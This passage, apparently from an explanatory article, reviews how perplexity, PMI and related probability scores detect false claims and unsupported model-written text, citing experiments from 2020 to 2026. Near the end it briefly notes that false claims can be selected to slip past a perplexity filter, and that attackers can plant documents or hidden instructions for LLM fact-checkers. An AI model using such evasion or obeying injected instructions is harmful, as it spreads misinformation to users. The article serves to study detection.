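With random errors, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, the largest in the main experiment. With the consistent false rule, it got between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability, so the shares below 50% don't show that the models favoured the false rule. Where the lengths were equal, the correct solution's share in the largest model was 49.3%.

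The 59.0% preference is modest, and smaller models trained on the same text didn't show it. Larger models, up to 3.08 billion parameters, preferred the correct solution about 55% to 57% of the time when the errors were random and about 50% when they followed a consistent rule. One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Models with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution over that rule's version 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for this.

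Researchers usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which overstates a model's preference for the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among ten errors. The model is as likely to be wrong as right, but the correct solution is ten times as likely as any one error. In the 86-million-parameter model, counting only the error that appeared in the training text raised the correct solution's share from 59.0% to 77.6%. The correct solution had the lower perplexity in 87.4% of such pairs.

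For a fact-checker, the inflated figure is the more relevant one. A perplexity threshold requires only that each false claim be hard to predict, even if the model doesn't favour truth overall. False claims usually are hard to predict when the errors differ widely from one another. Goose fat, disinfectant helicopters and infected parcels are errors of this kind, so the hypothesis has a sound basis. It fails when people keep repeating the same error. In a 418-million-parameter model, the correct solution had the lower perplexity in 87.3% of pairs with random errors, but in only 49.4% of pairs where the errors followed the consistent rule. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, the false version had the lower perplexity in 72% of pairs.

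Krestnikov found something similar in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced every name in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, using one fixed list of substitutions, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on the mixture gave the true paragraph a lower perplexity than the altered one in 46% to 49% of pairs.

A low perplexity score before the model has seen any evidence is a warning sign that the claim may be a familiar falsehood. A low score after the model has seen the evidence is then little indication of whether the evidence supports the claim.

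### Fluent machine-written text

In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-70B write millions of false passages of around 500 words in six styles. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, and the averages ranged from 5.4 for passages in the style of Wikipedia to 8.2 for passages in "confident language". By comparison, the lowest score for a false claim in the appendix to Lee and colleagues' 2020 paper was 42.0.

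Those numbers aren't enough to conclude that machine-written falsehoods are easier to predict than human ones, because a 500-word passage gives the model far more context than a one-sentence claim does, and the two groups used different versions of GPT-2. Peng and colleagues also reported no perplexities for the true passages that LLaMA-3-70B wrote for the same benchmark, so we can't tell whether the false ones were easier or harder to predict than comparable true text. However, a threshold of 20, which suited the short medical claims, would pass the average false passage in every style.

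*LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (2025) compares the perplexity of real and fake news. Among articles written by people, real news had lower perplexity than fake news, which fits the general statement. But fake news generated by language models had lower perplexity than the real news. The fakes that the models wrote with the fewest constraints had the lowest perplexity.

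Lower perplexity did not predict higher accuracy in machine-written texts on scientific topics either. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the perplexity of such texts with their FactScore, a measure of how many of a text's individual facts are correct. Models trained with a technique that protects the privacy of the training data often wrote text with lower perplexity than ordinary models did, but with more factual errors.

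People can even select falsehoods for their low perplexity. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how to build harder tests of whether models can tell true from false. The model under test generates false alternatives to a true statement, and the researchers keep those whose perplexity is lower than the true statement's or only slightly higher. Someone who wanted to get misinformation past a known perplexity filter could select false claims the same way.

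A user can test whether fluency is distorting the scores by having a language model write true and false passages of the same length and style. If the two groups get similar scores, a low score for a machine-written passage is very little evidence that the passage is true.

### What evidence can repair

Evidence is most useful against familiar falsehoods. Putting a reliable sentence before the claim can make the correct version more probable than the one people usually repeat. The FEVER results fell to the level of guessing without evidence, which shows that evidence can supply information the claim lacks. But the evidence has to state the truth in different words from the falsehood. Articles that debunk a myth usually repeat it first, as in the ibuprofen example, and this can make the myth easier to predict.

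Evidence helps much less with odd wording. The model that gave the Oscar Health claim its extreme score had already trained on the evidence, and no reliable source would make "Helth" or "Imagine that" likely. Evidence partly helps with length, since it gives the model some context for the first words of a short claim. But the other words in a long text still dilute the effect of one false word on the score, so the user has to split the text into separate claims.

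In fluent machine-written text, evidence can change the probabilities of the words that carry the facts, but the rest of the prose stays easy to predict. Subtracting the claim's log probability without evidence from its log probability with evidence would remove some of this effect and some of the effect of odd wording.

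## How later factuality scores use conditional probability

Since 2021, several other groups have scored a text by its probability given a source, mostly to find errors in model-written summaries and answers. Their papers don't cite the two fact-checking papers by Lee and colleagues, so these scores were developed separately from the perplexity method. But the groups designed them to correct the main weakness of evidence-conditioned perplexity, which is that some texts are easy or hard to predict whatever the evidence is.

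### Subtracting the claim's own probability

Evidence-conditioned perplexity depends both on how predictable a claim is by itself and on how much the evidence helps. To isolate the second part, a user can score the claim twice, with the evidence and without it, and subtract. If $c_{<i}$ stands for the claim tokens before $c_i$, the score per token is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p(c_i\mid e,c_{<i})-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p(c_i\mid c_{<i})$$

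Without the division by *C*, this is $\log\frac{p(c\mid e)}{p(c)}$, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the claim and the evidence. It is zero if the evidence doesn't change the claim's probability, positive if the evidence raises it and negative if the evidence lowers it. The per-token score is the logarithm of the ratio of the claim's perplexity without the evidence to its perplexity with the evidence.

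Here is an invented example with two claims, one fluent and false, the other awkward and true.

| Claim | Average log probability alone | With evidence | Perplexity with evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, false | −2.0 | −1.9 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Awkward, true | −5.0 | −3.5 | 33.1 | 1.5 |

A perplexity threshold of 20 would pass the false claim and flag the true one. The change in perplexity when evidence is added ranks them correctly, because the false claim's perplexity fell only from 7.4 to 6.7, while the true claim's fell from 148.4 to 33.1.

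In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) tested how much this helps. They paired an accurate summary of a news article with an inaccurate one and counted how often a model scored the accurate summary higher. People wrote the accurate summaries, and the researchers removed anything the article didn't support. The table shows the results in per cent for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, where guessing would get 50%.

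| Score | Errors in summaries by other models (BBC) | Errors that a program inserted (BBC) | Misleading sentences copied from the article (CNN, Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability per token | 32.1 | 97.8 | 1.8 |
| Log probability, total | 48.6 | 98.5 | 16.6 |
| PMI per token | 72.4 | 75.1 | 9.2 |
| PMI, total | 59.3 | 72.9 | 2.4 |

Log probability per token ranks texts exactly as evidence-conditioned perplexity does. On the summaries by other models, this ranking was correct for less than a third of the pairs, far below chance, while ranking by PMI per token was correct for 72.4%. The gain was about as large with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 in the 2021 fact-checking paper, from 26.0% to 69.2%.

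Much of the problem was style, because language models tend to assign higher probability to the wording of model-written text than to that of human-written text. When Tam and colleagues paired the human summary with an accurate model-written one, BLOOM's log probability per token was still higher for the human summary in only 24.3% of pairs. PMI per token was higher for the human summary in 46.2%, so the subtraction removed nearly all of the advantage that model-written summaries had.

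The subtraction worsened results on errors that a program inserted by swapping a name or number or negating a verb. Tam and colleagues suggest that these edits often produce clumsy sentences, to which a model assigns low probability whatever the article contains. Raw probability can therefore get excellent results on such a test while mostly detecting clumsy edits.

On the negated verbs alone, PMI per token was right in 83.4% of pairs, a more encouraging result than the near-chance one for the negated medical claims. But this test is easier, because it compares two versions of one sentence and so needs no threshold, and because the false version is probably the one with "not" in most pairs. BLOOM is also about 1,500 times the size of the GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues used for their negation test.

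No version of the score could detect errors caused by copying sentences out of context. In one example, an energy company's chief executive says "we have worked hard to do the right thing". The summary puts his words straight after a sentence about the commission that fined the company, so "we" seems to mean the commission. Every word comes from the article, so the summary is very easy to predict from the article, and subtracting the summary's own probability can't change that. The ibuprofen claim in the 2020 preprint had low perplexity for much the same reason.

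### Masking the source or adding a prompt

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, had already used a similar subtraction in a score called CoCo. Their scoring model was trained to summarise, and such a model gives almost every word a probability near zero if its source is empty. CoCo therefore keeps the article but masks the parts relevant to the summary. The score is the average drop this causes in the probability of the summary's key words, such as nouns and verbs.

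In one summary of an article about Tiger Woods practising for the Masters, the drop was 0.63 for "Monday" and 0.41 for "Augusta", which are both in the article, but only 0.03 for "American", which isn't. Woods is American, but the word still gets a low score because the score, like the Supported and Unsupported labels of 2021, depends on whether the source supports a claim, not whether it is true.

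She, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *CoP*, argued that a masked article reads so badly that it distorts the probabilities. Their method leaves the article whole and adds the summary to the input for the second run. This makes unsupported words much more probable but has little effect on words the article already supports, so here a large difference between the two runs suggests an error.

The CoP paper also compares both corrections with the plain probability of the summary given the article, which the CoCo paper doesn't include among its baselines. These are correlations with human ratings of accuracy:

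| Summaries | Plain probability | CoCo | CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BBC | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

CoCo did clearly worse than plain probability on the first set, and CoP's lead was small on both. Each set has fewer than 240 summaries, so gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The corrections probably had less to correct here than in Tam and colleagues' test, because a single model wrote all the summaries in each set, so there was no difference between human and machine style to remove.

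### Text that the model wrote itself

In the methods described so far, the scoring model did not generate the text it scores. When a model scores its own output, most of the words are probable because generation favors probable words. Using the scores to find errors therefore depends on whether the less probable words tend to be wrong.

Nayeon Lee herself turned to machine-written text during an internship at NVIDIA. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models continue a prompt and checked the results against Wikipedia with two measures. The first was the share of named entities (such as people, places and dates) in the text that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The second was the share of continuations that followed from a Wikipedia sentence, according to a separate model trained to detect whether one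 sentence entails another. On 200 continuations, these measures had correlations of −0.77 and 0.81 with the labels of an expert, who was one of the paper's authors. The correlations were only about half as strong with a majority vote that included two crowd workers.

The evaluation also uses perplexity, but only to measure fluency, alongside measures of diversity and repetition. Two years after the preprint, Lee was using other tools to measure falseness.

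The 2022 paper contains some evidence that more probable text is more accurate. When the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, always chose the most probable next token, 20.9% of the named entities in its text were missing from Wikipedia's article, compared with 33.3% when it drew at random from the most probable tokens. But about 16% of the text produced with the first method ended in repetition, compared with 0.1% with the second.

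A language model may give a word a low probability because several facts could come next, because several synonyms would fit, or because it is uncertain about the fact itself. Only the last of these bears on accuracy. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) propose a score, Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), that is meant to measure only uncertainty about the fact.

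For each word, the method takes the model's ten likeliest candidates for that position. An entailment model then compares the text with each candidate against the text as written. Candidates that entail the original count as the same meaning, and those that contradict it count as a rival version of the same fact. The method drops any others, on the assumption that they would have begun a different claim. Then

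$$\mathrm{CCP}(\text{word})=\frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning})+P(\text{contradicting})}$$

Suppose a model writes "He worked as a physician", with invented probabilities of 0.3 for "physician", 0.3 for "doctor", 0.1 for "lawyer" and 0.3 for "volunteer". The CCP counts "doctor" together with "physician" because they mean the same thing, and leaves out "volunteer" because a physician can also be a volunteer. Only "lawyer" contradicts the claim, so the CCP of "physician" is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, compared with its plain probability of 0.3. The method multiplies these values over the words of a claim, ignoring function words such as "the", and subtracts the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty.

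Fadeeva and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. It requires no threshold for calling a claim false. A perfect ranking gets 1, while guessing or treating every claim alike gets 0.5, however common one label is.

In tests of claim-conditioned probability (CCP), language models wrote biographies of 100 famous people, which were split into single claims that an automatic checker, FactScore, compared with Wikipedia. CCP had an AUC of 0.66 for both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, where plain perplexity had 0.58. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, possibly because OpenAI's interface gave only five candidates per word. On 100 Vicuna claims that people had labelled, CCP reached 0.78, FactScore 0.72 and perplexity 0.65, but a lead of 0.06 on so few claims is weak evidence that CCP is better than FactScore.

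CCP improves on perplexity and adds only 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the step that splits the text into claims. But it uses no evidence, so it can't detect a familiar falsehood that the model generates with high confidence.

### Answers written from retrieved documents

Many current systems search for documents and have a model write an answer from them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Checking whether the documents support the answer is close to the task Lee and colleagues set in 2021. Researchers often include perplexity as a baseline for this check.

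It does poorly in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025). With Llama2-7B, its AUC was 0.51 on RAGTruth and 0.68 on Dolly, two sets of answers that people had checked for unsupported statements. The paper's own detector, RAGLens, reached 0.84 and 0.88 with the same model. RAGLens breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, selects the roughly 1,000 that best predict errors, and combines their contributions into one score.

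At least some of the perplexity figures are probably copies, and the December 2025 result is probably not a new measurement. *ReDeEP* (2024), an earlier paper on the same problem, gives the same two values to four decimal places, 0.5091 and 0.6825. Both papers also give exactly these values for Llama2-13B, although that model wrote different answers, and two models are unlikely to match so closely by chance. For Llama3-8B, *ReDeEP* gives 0.62 on RAGTruth and 0.59 on Dolly. These scores are also weak, but they reverse the order of the two datasets.

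Xiong and colleagues also leave it unclear exactly what the baseline measured. They credit it to a 2023 paper on recognising unfamiliar inputs and give no formula. It is presumably the perplexity of the whole answer under the model that wrote it, given the question and documents. If so, the longer the answer, the less any single error changes the score.

The experiments in *ReDeEP* suggest a further reason for the poor results. When Llama models made unsupported statements, they drew more on knowledge stored during training and less on what they had copied from the documents. Perplexity can't separate these two sources, because a fact the model remembers well can be very probable even if it appears nowhere in the documents. PMI is an obvious remedy to try, since it subtracts the log-probability the model gives the statement without the documents, but neither paper includes it as a baseline.

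RAGLens also had the advantage of training on labeled examples from RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers, while perplexity can rank answers without labels. P(True) is a fairer comparison because it needs no training either. Like perplexity, it uses conditional probability, but it measures how likely the model is to reply "True" when asked whether an answer is true, instead of how likely the answer's text is. With Llama2-7B, P(True) had an AUC of 0.71 on RAGTruth, well above perplexity, but 0.62 on Dolly, somewhat below perplexity.

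### Checking claims against evidence in 2025 and 2026

Asking a model for a verdict has become a standard approach. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors built on large language models, systems that retrieve evidence before judging a claim, and agents that search and use other tools over several steps. Unlike a perplexity score, such systems can explain their reasoning. But an attacker can plant false documents where the system will find them, which would also distort a perplexity score, or hide instructions to the model in the text it reads. An agent can also carry an early mistake through all its later steps.

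The main alternative is to train a verifier on labelled examples. Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens, a verifier that uses Llama2-7B, on RAGTruth and tested it, without retraining, on two other collections of summaries, AggreFact and TofuEval. RAGLens had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.76, while Llama2-7B had 0.57 and 0.56 when they asked it to reason step by step and give a verdict.

Llama2 dates from 2023, so these numbers are a poor guide to verdicts from the best models of 2026. Training data also mattered a great deal. A detector trained on AggreFact alone had an AUC of 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing.

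A probability score is still useful where labels are scarce and there are many claims to check. It takes one run of a small open model, or two if the score without evidence is subtracted from the score with it, so a fact-checking team can use it to decide which claims to send first to a stronger model or a person. It can also show which words in a claim the evidence does not make more likely, so the checker knows where to start. For both purposes, the team needs access to the model's token probabilities, and the difference between the scores with and without evidence is a better default than raw perplexity, particularly when some claims come from people and others from machines.
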